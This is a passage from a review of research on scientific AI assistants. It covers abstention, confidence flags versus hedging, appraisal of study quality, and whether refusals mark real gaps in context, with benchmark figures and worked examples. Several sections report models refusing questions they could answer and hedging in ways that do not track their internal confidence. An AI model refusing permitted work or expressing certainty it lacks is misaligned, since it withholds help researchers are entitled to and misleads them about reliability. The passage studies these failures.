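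The flaw in the largest margin can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment, Abdaljalil and colleagues stopped the system from splitting the questions, so there was only one condition and the largest margin couldn't hide any others. Accuracy rose from 35% to 55% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55% with Mistral, which suggests that splitting had caused many of the errors. But the error rate still rose from 45% to 47.2% when the system declined a fifth of the questions, which suggests that the support and contradiction scores are also flawed.

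On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error rate does fall. With GPT-4o mini, it drops from 60.5% at full coverage to 50.6% at 80% coverage. But the test set is a problem, because every claim the researchers scored must have had the label "not enough information." When they switched off the evidence check in another experiment, the system defaulted to that label for every claim, and its accuracy was 1.000.

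The other figures are also consistent with only one label being present. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the labels, here "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". A system that is perfect on one label and scores zero on the other two gets 0.333, the value the paper reports. When the researchers forced the system to choose a definite verdict, its accuracy was 0.000. The full system's macro-F1 of 0.189, at an accuracy of 39.5%, is also what the formula gives if only one label was present.

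That isn't what SciFact normally contains. *Fact or Fiction*, which introduced the dataset, describes 1,400 expert-written claims paired with abstracts that contain evidence about them. A loading error that gave every claim the default label could explain the result, though the tables aren't enough to confirm it. Abdaljalil and colleagues call the perfect score "illusory" and say it proves that the evidence check is essential. They don't go on to conclude that their main SciFact results have the same defect. If no claim in the test was supported or refuted, every definite verdict was wrong, and withholding any of them would have lowered the error rate. The fall from 60.5% to 50.6% therefore doesn't show that the system can tell good verdicts from bad ones.

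The paper also reports an average error rate over the whole range of coverage. On PubMedQA, this average is lower than the error rate at full coverage for every model, which suggests that errors become rarer when the system declines most questions. But the calculation seems to leave out part of the range, because the paper reports averages of 0.843 and 0.833 where the system got every SciFact claim wrong and the average should have been 1. If a similar share is missing on PubMedQA, it accounts for all of the apparent gain with Flan-T5 and some of it with GPT-5.2. Declining most questions may still reduce errors, but a researcher would have to accept a system that rarely answers.

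The remaining support is mostly theoretical. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that if less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones, declining more of them can't raise the error rate. The proof is sound, but it applies only where its assumption holds, and on PubMedQA the least confident answers were, if anything, the better ones. The results also don't support the claim that declining matters more than the choice of model. Using Flan-T5 instead of GPT-5.2 lowered the PubMedQA error rate by 21 percentage points, while declining a fifth of the questions didn't lower it at all. The argument for declining depends on an assistant being able to tell its weaker answers from its stronger ones, and this experiment provides little evidence that it can.

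Splitting a claim is still useful regardless of the confidence score, because it leaves a record of which condition lacked evidence. A developer could show that record to the researcher.

### Conditions that are easy to miss

A developer could drop the separate evidence checker and have a stronger language model judge the whole claim. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *When Verification Fails*. They passed a claim only if the evidence supported every condition in it, and they suspected that models often check only the most prominent condition.

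Ordinary tests can't reveal when a model checks only the most prominent condition in a claim. Their false claims usually get something obvious wrong, such as a number or the direction of a trend, so a model that takes this shortcut still answers correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote claims in which the prominent condition was true and a less obvious one was false.

The researchers began with a true claim and its source, which was a clinical trial report, a scientific table or a chart. GPT-5-mini listed five facts that a reader could take directly from the source, followed by three statements combining those facts, and three broader conclusions. The researchers then had one of the combined statements or conclusions altered but left the five facts unchanged. For instance, the altered version might stretch a finding beyond the group it applied to. People checked the results and removed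 ambiguous claims, leaving about 200 for each type of source.

All eight commercial models did worse on these claims than on ordinary false ones, by between 2 and 26.7 percentage points. The results for charts show the range:

| Model | Ordinary false claims rejected | Claims with a less obvious error rejected | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 83.1% | 52.6% |
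| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87.3% | 60.6% | 75.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude accepted far fewer false claims than Gemini, but they also rejected nearly half of the true ones, as the last column shows. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini stricter instructions, including one to list every part of the claim before judging it, it accepted fewer false claims and fewer true ones, and its results moved towards Claude's. The instructions made Gemini more reluctant to accept claims but no better at telling true ones from false ones. A developer who adds "check every condition" to an assistant's prompt may get a similar result.

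It's less clear that a shortcut is to blame. Claims that require combining several facts are harder to check, so a model could process every condition and still get them wrong. Liu and colleagues' next experiment tends to support this explanation. Giving the models the relevant facts one by one brought no consistent improvement, but also explaining how the facts fit together did help, which suggests that the models had the facts but failed to draw the conclusion.

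In the compound K case, there is no evidence for or against the second condition, whereas in Liu and colleagues' test, evidence contradicts the less obvious condition. Their results don't show whether missing or contradictory evidence is harder for a model to notice. Their strict standard would rightly reject the claim about old mice, but it uses the same word for false claims and untested ones. An assistant built on it would still have to tell the researcher whether the claim was false or untested.

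### Judging the quality of studies

Both methods check whether a text supports a claim, but not whether the study is reliable. The sentence "compound K improved memory" gets the same support score whether the experiment used six mice or 600. An assistant has to assess the quality of the studies before it can call evidence weak in the sense a Cochrane reviewer means.

Polzak and colleagues' test comes closest to measuring this. They gave 24 models 284 questions, along with the studies the Cochrane reviewers had used, so the models didn't have to search. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models were more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence more certain. They did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". In those uncertain cases, they tended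 to pick a more definite answer.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to summarise each study's design and participants and grade its evidence before answering. The models still did worse when the studies disagreed with the reviewers' conclusion, so the instruction alone didn't make them as sceptical as the reviewers.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack the scepticism of human experts. The results suggest this, but other things could have lowered the scores. Only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, so the models often had to judge a study from its abstract, which may not mention the flaw that worried the reviewers. The models were also scored against the reviewers' published conclusions. A second group of experts, given only the abstracts, might have disagreed with those conclusions fairly often, especially where the evidence was weak.

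DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.5% of questions when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and on 41.2% when none did. But DeepSeek V3 also decided which studies agreed, by answering each question from one study at a time. If it misread every study on a question, that question would have counted as one with no agreement, so some of the gap reflects how well it reads studies rather than how well it weighs conflicting evidence. The results also cover only models from spring 2025 or earlier.

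Other researchers have tested narrower parts of appraisal, such as judging risk of bias, the chance that the way a study was run has distorted its result. For clinical trials, reviewers often use RoB 2, which covers five areas: how the trial assigned patients to groups, whether treatment departed from the plan, whether results are missing, how researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported only some of their analyses. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests whether a model can work out the overall rating from the five area ratings. This resembles the problem of combining conditions, because a trial that assigned its patients perfectly is still unsound if it lost half of their results. *ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which a model drafts the RoB 2 answers and a person reviews them. It also provides 8,954 answered questions about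 521 trials in children.

Models do well on the more clerical parts of assessing a paper. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) applied STROBE, a checklist for reports of observational studies, to rheumatology papers. Overall agreement among the models, the human reviewers and the papers' own authors was 85%, and the models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting items. However, Gemini 3 Pro and the senior reviewer agreed less often than chance on whether a paper had dealt properly with patients who dropped out. That item was an extreme case, as average agreement was only slightly lower on the methods items than on the presentation items. But a paper can satisfy a reporting checklist even if the study is poor, as long as it describes the study fully.

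*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared models with specialists on questions about papers on how microbes cause cancer. On the multiple-choice questions, it found that the models performed about as well as the specialists, and GPT-5 was among those that agreed most with the expert consensus. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Polzak and colleagues' results, because choosing the best description of a paper from a list is easier than deciding, from several papers that disagree, that no conclusion is justified.

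For now, an assistant is probably safer reporting the facts on which an appraisal would rest, such as "nine patients, no control group", than giving its own grade. A researcher can check and weigh those facts in a minute, without having to trust a grade such as "low quality", which models have not yet been shown to assign reliably.

One scientist's experience suggests that research tools much newer than those Polzak and colleagues tested still have this difficulty. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Science and used it mainly to write literature reviews. He told Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, that he could get it to weigh the quality of papers to some extent, but that this needed more work. He thinks developers will have to build scientific method into training data, because the job is now "about doubting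 the next token", the next piece of text that a model would otherwise just predict.

An assistant has to open a study before it can appraise it, and many don't. *K-Bench* (2026) recorded what models did with real requests from scientists. GPT-5.6 Sol used a tool for checking sources in 34% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 30%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra never used it. Models fetched the content of a page in 2% to 66% of their runs, depending on the model. Some requests may have needed no literature, but a model that fetches a page in only 2% of its runs will seldom have read the studies whose quality it describes.

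## How a confidence flag differs from hedging in prose

After judging the evidence, an assistant must also convey its doubts to the researcher. It can hedge with a word such as "may" in a sentence, as scientists do in their papers, or it can attach a confidence flag. The two differ because writers also hedge for reasons other than doubt.

### What hedges do in research papers

Scientists hedge often. The linguist Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, counted about one hedge every two or three sentences in 26 articles on cell and molecular biology. A set of 56 articles from eight fields averaged 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, and the most common were "may", "would" and "possible".

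Hyland gives three reasons why writers hedge. The first is accuracy, because "X may cause Y" describes the state of knowledge better than "X causes Y" when the matter is unsettled. The second is self-protection. Academic reputations depend on making the strongest claim the evidence allows, and "it seems that" limits the damage if the claim turns out to be wrong. The third is politeness. Readers can only accept a flat assertion, whereas by writing "we suggest" an author treats reviewers and other colleagues as entitled to judge for themselves. Hyland finds that it is often impossible to attribute a hedge to a single motive, so a reader who sees "may" can't be sure whether the evidence is weak or the writer is just being careful or polite.

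The number of hedges also depends on the audience. Hyland found nearly three times as many in research articles as in textbooks from the same three disciplines. Textbook authors mostly present facts their field accepts and don't have to win over experts. *Writing without conviction?*, a study of molecular biology articles, similarly argues that nobody can fully understand scientific hedging without considering its social and institutional setting.

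A language model trained on this prose learns where hedging words usually appear. It can write "may" in a sentence about a new drug because papers on new drugs often use the word, regardless of what the studies in its context found. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that a model could learn a rule such as "hedge whenever the question contains a rare name" without drawing on its own uncertainty. Compound K is one such name. Copying can also produce too few hedges. Yona, Geva and Matias note that models learn from mostly authoritative text and rarely express doubt until someone trains them to.

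### Three tests for a flag

Three tests separate a flag from a hedge:

- It attaches to one identifiable claim.
- It uses a defined scale.
- It changes when the evidence changes.

The table applies them to the hedged and flagged replies about compound K.

| Test | "Compound K may improve memory in mice older than 18 months." | The same claim without "may", marked "Confidence: low (50 to 65 of every 100 answers with this mark prove correct)" |
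|---|---|---|
| One identifiable claim | Doubtful. "May" could mean that the effect is uncertain, or that only some mice show it. | Yes, the sentence before the mark |
| Defined scale | No | Yes |
| Changes with the evidence | Not reliably. An author with two good studies of old mice might still write "may". | It should, but one reply can't show it |

To test whether a confidence flag responds to evidence, a developer has to ask the same question again with different context. Adding a sound study of 20-month-old mice should raise the confidence, while adding a fourth abstract about young mice should barely change it. If the flag stays at "low" every time, it is no more informative than a hedge in prose.

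Long answers make it harder to attach a flag to one claim. A literature summary might contain 20 claims, some from large trials and others from a single abstract. If the summary ends with "Confidence: medium", the researcher can't tell which of the 20 claims that flag covers.

A carefully chosen hedge can pass all three tests. Suppose a developer's style guide allows "suggests" only when exactly one controlled study has tested the claim in the right population, and "shows" only when at least two have done so and agree. The assistant finds one controlled study of 20-month-old mice and writes, "This study suggests that compound K improves memory in mice older than 18 months." The word applies to one claim, the guide defines it, and the assistant would change it to "shows" if a second such study agreed. "Suggests" therefore gives a researcher who has read the guide much of the information a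 flag would.

Hedging that follows the guide still differs from a confidence flag in two ways. The guide's scale measures the strength of the evidence, so the researcher still has no probability to compare with a threshold for acting on the answer. Most readers will also never have seen the guide, so they will understand "suggests" however they normally do.

### How readers interpret defined probability words

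The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses everyday words to stand for defined probability ranges in its reports. In its 2007 report, "virtually certain" means a probability above 99%, "very likely" above 90% and "likely" above 66%. "Unlikely" means below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as intended. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them altered, and asked what probability the IPCC's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the terms, and others saw a numerical range beside each one.

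| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Individual answers varied more than the medians show. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers, the typical reader also gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. The wording of the sentences may partly explain that result, because several combined "unlikely" with another negative and were hard to follow.

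Publishing the scale separately did little good. In a group that could open the IPCC's table at any time, only 13.5% of the ranges people gave fell wholly within the official ones, compared with 6.1% in the group without the table. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, but still left 41% of best estimates outside the official range, down from 53%.

The same pattern appears outside Illinois. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers placed the words closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readers interpreted the words as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when the numbers were shown too. Some people may have read "very likely (greater than 90%)" and still answered with a lower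 figure because they were giving their own view of the climate claim, since one of the researchers told reporters that people let their opinions colour their perceptions.

Budescu recommends changing the scale to suit its readers. He and his colleagues based new boundaries on how Americans use the four phrases in daily life, then applied them to answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26% within the IPCC's. He also wants ranges that don't overlap. Under the IPCC scale, an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

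These were members of the public reading about climate, and a scientist reading about mice might do better. Scientists may also be warier of confident wording. UT iSchool's *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?* describes a study of 15 participants, nearly all academics, who grew more suspicious of literature tools the more confident the tools sounded. Still, the word "low" alone invites the same confusion as "unlikely". The range should appear beside the word every time, because a definition on a help page is kept apart from the word, as it is in the IPCC's table.

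Even a printed range doesn't specify what the probability refers to. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. He concludes that the words express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis under some scoring method. The compound K flag is easier to interpret because its range refers to a share of answers that someone can count. The developer then has to find a method that produces numbers matching that share.

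### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which adds only a line to the reply and works with any model. But the model generates "90%" in the same way as the rest of its text, and may do so because confident answers usually come with high numbers. Yona, Geva and Matias cite growing evidence that the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, make it more overconfident. A developer can correct a consistent bias by checking past answers. If answers marked 90% prove right 70% of the time, the assistant can display 70% instead, but this doesn't help if the model writes "90%" beside good and bad answers alike.

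Some developers can look at the probabilities behind the text. A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. When one candidate is far more probable than the others, that shows confidence in the wording, which can differ from confidence in the claim. For example, a model may split the probability between "improves" and "enhances" when both words would make the same claim about a drug. Scores calculated from these probabilities also may not give the chance that an answer is correct. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) converts one such measure to a score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by eight and capping the result at 1, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that eight answers in ten are correct.

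Sampling needs no access to the model's internals. The developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and measures how well the answers agree. Suppose the assistant has answered that compound K improves memory in old mice, and the developer collects ten more answers:

| Content of the answer | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Compound K improves memory in old mice | 6 |
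| Compound K has no effect in old mice | 2 |
| Nobody has tested old mice | 2 |

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use a second model to judge which samples contradict the original claim. With K samples, the confidence is

C = 1 − (number of contradicting samples) / K

Two of the ten samples clearly contradict the claim, so C = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, provided that the judge doesn't also count "nobody has tested old mice" as a contradiction. If the developer counts only the samples that agree, confidence is 6/10, or 0.6. The two formulas give different results whenever some samples decline to answer, which is common when evidence is weak, so the developer has to decide how to count those samples before anyone can interpret the number.

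Semantic entropy, a method from Farquhar and colleagues (2024), measures how widely the samples scatter. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "improves memory" and "enhances recall" count together. If each group i contains a share pᵢ of the samples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Ten identical answers give an entropy of zero. The groups of six, two and two give about 1.37 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three groups. If the four dissenting answers had all said "no effect", the entropy would have been 0.97 bits, because there would have been two groups instead of three. High entropy is therefore a good warning that a question is unsettled, but it doesn't give the probability that any particular answer is right.

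Sampling and semantic entropy both miss an error that the model repeats in every sample. If it overlooks the age of the mice each time it reads the three abstracts, all ten sampled answers will be "improves". Agreement will be 1 and entropy 0, even though the abstracts don't support the answer. Running a new search with different keywords for each sample might catch a mistake caused by one bad set of passages, but not a misreading that the model makes with every set.

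Conformal methods use one of these scores, along with questions whose answers are known, to produce a list of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. Suppose a developer has 99 such questions and wants that chance to be at least 90%. For each question, the developer notes the confidence the model gave to the correct answer, then ranks the 99 values from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. For a new question, the assistant lists every candidate answer whose confidence reaches the cut-off. If new questions resemble the old ones, the lists will meet the 90% target on average. With a cut-off of 0.3, the compound K list would contain only "improves". With a cut-off of 0.15, it would contain all three answers, showing the researcher that the question is unsettled.

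The guarantee holds only if researchers' questions resemble those used to set the cut-off. A developer who sets the cut-off with questions about well-studied drugs has no guarantee for a compound described in only three abstracts. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy across all questions. If one question in ten is hard, the assistant can meet a 90% guarantee by answering 95% of the others correctly but only 45% of the hard ones, where the researcher most needs the warning.

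Calibration can hide a similar weakness in any of these methods. Yona, Geva and Matias give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help a reader choose which answers to trust. Researchers measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. According to Yona, Geva and Matias's review, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, and most methods fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions.

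Even with an AUROC in that range, a model has to withhold many correct answers to avoid most of its errors. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 got a quarter of its answers wrong. To bring the error rate down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have had to withhold about 28%. The results they reviewed come mostly from older models answering without a search tool, so a current scientific assistant might do better, but a researcher shouldn't expect a flag to separate right answers from wrong ones cleanly.

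### Whether the wording matches the confidence

A number obtained by sampling also makes it possible to check a model's hedges. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed comparing how certain an answer sounds, its decisiveness D, with the model's internal confidence C. For one claim, the match is

F = 1 − |D − C|

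If the model writes "definitely" (D = 1) but half its samples contradict the claim (C = 0.5), F is 0.5. A model that is nearly always sure and always sounds certain would get a high average F over all answers, even if its wording doesn't depend on its confidence, so researchers average F within each band of confidence and then across the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores close to 1 in the top band and close to 0 in the bottom one, or about 0.5 overall. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) therefore treats 0.5 as the score for wording with no link to confidence, and 1 as a perfect match.

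Decisiveness is usually measured by having another model rate how certain an answer sounds. A rating prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) assigns a decisiveness of 1 to a reply that avoids the question, the same score as a flat assertion. If a developer averaged those ratings without removing such replies, declining would make the assistant appear more certain.

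In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva found that the models of the time conveyed their uncertainty poorly. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested more models and prompts. Its best prompts told a model that it had good insight into its own confidence. Gani and colleagues report that these prompts helped models convey their uncertainty more accurately but did not fix the problem.

Liu and Cohan then tested a weaker requirement, that a model be consistent in how it uses hedging phrases. If a model consistently used "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly", a researcher could still learn what it meant. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedging phrase, treating unhedged sentences as a separate category. The spread below is the standard deviation of those averages divided by their mean. The last two columns show how far a phrase's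 average was from the model's actual confidence in new sentences.

| Model | Spread between phrases | Average error, same task | Average error, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

If the mean confidence is 0.8, a spread of 0.08 is a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's choice of phrase makes little difference. GPT-5's phrases differ more, but someone who learned what they mean on one kind of question would be off by 26 points on another. The models ranked the phrases in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but for several models most of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from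 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether these models hedge therefore seems to carry some information about their confidence, but the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" seems to carry very little.

Gani and colleagues looked at reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two models with versions that other researchers had trained on long worked solutions in mathematics and science. These are the results on graduate-level questions, with internal confidence estimated from the models' hidden states, the numbers they compute while generating text:

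| Model | Decisiveness of the wording | Internal confidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| The same, after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| The same, after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

After the training, the models wrote many more phrases of hesitation and self-correction, while their internal confidence rose slightly. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can learn to express doubt without becoming less confident. The prompts from *MetaFaith* made reasoning models' answers more accurate, but they barely changed how well the models' wording matched their internal confidence.

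The high scores before training call for some caution because Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model actually shows. Qwen2.5 could score 0.88 largely because its wording and its internal confidence were both high nearly all the time. Correlations better show whether wording and confidence move together. From one step of reasoning to the next, the average correlation was 0.45 when the researchers estimated confidence from token probabilities, 0.21 from hidden states and 0.16 from sampling. The methods give different results for the same text, and Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single internal confidence for its words to match. A developer who publishes a flag's scale should therefore also say how the assistant calculates the number.

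The experiment is a limited guide to scientific assistants because most of the models are small and the wording comes from their intermediate reasoning, which a researcher may never read. Liu and Cohan's results are closer to what a researcher sees, but they come from brief answers by models instructed to use at most one hedge per sentence.

### Giving the reason for the doubt

The best argument for prose is that it can explain why the model is unsure, which a number alone cannot do. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that a model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. "It depends on what you mean by memory" and "I found no studies of old mice" might both come with a confidence of 40%, but rewording the question would help only with the first.

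However, a bare "may" doesn't explain the uncertainty either, and a developer can add an explanation to a flag. The low-confidence mark for compound K could end with "because all three studies tested young mice". Budescu, Broomell and Por recommended much the same for climate reports. They wanted a numerical range beside each probability word and a note on whether the uncertainty came from poor measurements, too little data or an incomplete understanding of the process. But a reason after every sentence would make a literature review too long to read, so an assistant would have to keep flags for the claims that the researcher is likely to act on.

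The reason an assistant gives for its confidence flag is also generated text, and a model can produce a plausible reason as easily as it can produce "may". A developer can check the reason in the same way as the confidence number, by changing the evidence it mentions. If an assistant says it is unsure because of the age of the mice studied, and still says so after someone adds a good study of 20-month-old mice, the researcher has no more cause to trust that explanation than a "perhaps".

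## What a refusal says about missing context

When an assistant replies "I can't answer this for mice older than 18 months", the researcher has to decide whether to look for another paper. Searching helps only if the answer exists but was missing from the assistant's context. Published tests can be used to estimate roughly how often the context lacked the answer when a model refused, and for some models the figure is surprisingly low.

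### Kinds of missing context

A question is missing context if the assistant could answer it once someone supplied a particular item that already exists. A result that would take a new experiment doesn't count.

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, separates questions that more information would make answerable from questions that have no agreed answer. The first group includes "underspecified context", where the material lacks a key detail, and "underspecified intent", where it is unclear what the person wants to know. Questions in the second group, "answer unknown", stay unanswerable even with more detail. Scientific assistants also have to deal with failed searches, unreadable files and false premises.

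| Kind | Variant of the compound K question | What would help | Missing context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | "How much did compound K improve memory in this experiment?" The pasted table has scores for the treated mice but none for the controls. | The control group's scores | Yes |
| Underspecified intent | "Does compound K work in old mice?" The researcher could mean memory, lifespan or safety. | The outcome the researcher has in mind | Yes |
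| Failed retrieval | "Does compound K improve memory in mice older than 18 months?" A study exists, but its authors used the compound's chemical name. | The paper | Yes |
| Unreadable file | The same question, with a PDF whose results appear only in a scanned figure that the assistant can't read | A readable copy | Yes |
| False premise | "Why does compound K stop working at 18 months?" No study has found that it does. | A correction to the question | Usually not |
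| Unknown answer | The original question, if nobody has tested old mice | A new experiment | No |

Missing context can also keep the assistant from recognizing a false premise, for example when its search missed the one paper that refutes that premise.

The hardest reasons for a refusal to tell apart are failed retrieval and a question nobody has answered, because the assistant has the same three abstracts about young mice in both cases. If it judges only from those abstracts, it will write the same refusal either way. Someone has to search again to find out which reason applies.

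### Taking the context away

To study missing context, Wen and colleagues (2024) deliberately removed it and checked whether six models declined to answer. The newest model was GPT-4o, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The questions came from SQuAD2 (general knowledge), PubMedQA and BioASQ (biomedical yes/no questions), and QASPER (questions about computer science papers). For each question, the model got the proper passage, no passage, an irrelevant passage from another question, or the proper passage with an irrelevant one added. The table shows how often GPT-4o declined questions that the proper passage answers.

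| Question set | Proper passage | No passage | Irrelevant passage | Proper and irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2 | 5.1% | 40.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
| PubMedQA | 30.1% | 91.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| BioASQ | 0% | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| QASPER | 41.1% | 97.5% | 94.3% | 47.7% |

Ideally, the model would answer every question when it has the right passage. Without the passage, it would decline most questions but could still answer some from general knowledge.

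On SQuAD2 and PubMedQA, all six models declined answerable questions more often with an irrelevant passage than with no passage. The most extreme case was Flan-T5, an older open model, which declined none of the answerable PubMedQA questions without a passage and 91.5% with an irrelevant one. Even an irrelevant passage may cue a model to answer from the text, whereas a question alone looks like a request for general knowledge. On QASPER, five of the six models showed the reverse pattern, although Wen and colleagues write that the pattern was the same.

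Models were often less likely to decline yes/no questions. When given an irrelevant passage, none of the six models declined any BioASQ questions, and they tended to answer "no". Without a passage, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "yes". It still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced a key word with its opposite, for example in a question about whether a hormone is usually decreased in diabetes.

The instructions partly caused this problem, because they told the models to answer such questions only "yes" or "no" but also to reply "unanswerable" when unsure. When Wen and colleagues removed the yes/no instruction, Flan-T5 and Llama 2 declined much more readily. A developer who asks for one-word answers to keep replies short could accidentally cause the same problem.

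### How often a refusal marks a real gap

On QASPER, GPT-4o declined 98.6% of the questions that had no answer in the paper and 41.1% of the questions it could have answered from the passage provided. A researcher who has just received a refusal needs to know the share of refusals in which the context really lacked the answer, which the 98.6% figure does not measure.

Let u be the share of questions that the context can't answer, h the share of those that the model declines, and f the share of answerable questions that it declines. The share of refusals that mark a real gap is

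hu / [hu + f(1 − u)]

Suppose a researcher asks GPT-4o 1,000 questions and the context lacks the answer to 100 of them. The model would decline about 99 of those 100, but also about 370 of the 900 answerable questions. The context would therefore lack the answer in only 21% of the 469 refusals. If the context lacked the answer to 500 of the questions, the model would decline 493 of those and about 206 of the others, and the share would rise to 71%.

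The same calculation gives very different results for the other sets that include unanswerable questions:

| Question set | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Refusals that mark a gap, if 10% are unanswerable | Refusals that mark a gap, if 50% are unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | 98.6% | 41.1% | 21% | 71% |
| SQuAD2 | 83.5% | 5.1% | 65% | 94% |
| PubMedQA | 38.2% | 30.1% | 12% | 56% |

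GPT-4o declined a smaller share of the unanswerable questions on SQuAD2 than on QASPER, but its refusals on SQuAD2 were much stronger evidence of missing context because it rarely declined answerable questions there. A refusal multiplies the odds that context is missing by the refusal rate on unanswerable questions divided by the refusal rate on answerable ones. This ratio is about 16 for SQuAD2, 2.4 for QASPER and 1.3 for PubMedQA. The PubMedQA ratio is low partly because Wen and colleagues counted questions whose answer was "maybe" as unanswerable.

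Two details make the QASPER result look better than it is. First, the unanswerable questions came with no passage at all, which is the easiest kind of gap to notice. A search tool usually returns something related, and a model may well decline less often when it has a related passage. Second, the answer to an unanswerable question may not exist anywhere, so a gap in the context doesn't always mean that someone could have filled it. If the answer exists for half of the unanswerable questions, then at the 10% rate someone could have supplied it for only about one refusal in ten.

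### Whether the stated reason helps

A refusal that gives a reason should be more useful if the reason is correct. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 30 models could decline when they should and name the problem. They began with 100 general-knowledge questions that the leading models had answered correctly from a passage. Language models then altered the question or the passage, using 176 written methods covering six kinds of uncertainty at three levels of severity. At the mildest level the question can still be answered, and at the other two the model should decline. The researchers kept an altered case only if every checking model approved it, and selected 1,600 for the test.

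Each model had to answer or choose a refusal code that named the problem. This is how often the models, on average, chose the code for missing information:

| Actual problem | Example | Code for missing information chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The passage omits the chief executive's name | 88% |
| Wrong level of detail | A question about a city's average income, with only two salaries in the passage | 82% |
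| False premise | A question about a company's non-existent Mars division | 40% |
| Request for an opinion or prediction | Which of two paintings is more beautiful, given only their sizes | 36% |
| None, because the question is still answerable | A slight ambiguity that the passage resolves | 21% |
| Ambiguity | "The company", when the passage mentions two East India companies | 13% |
| Contradiction | Two different revenue figures for the same company | 2% |

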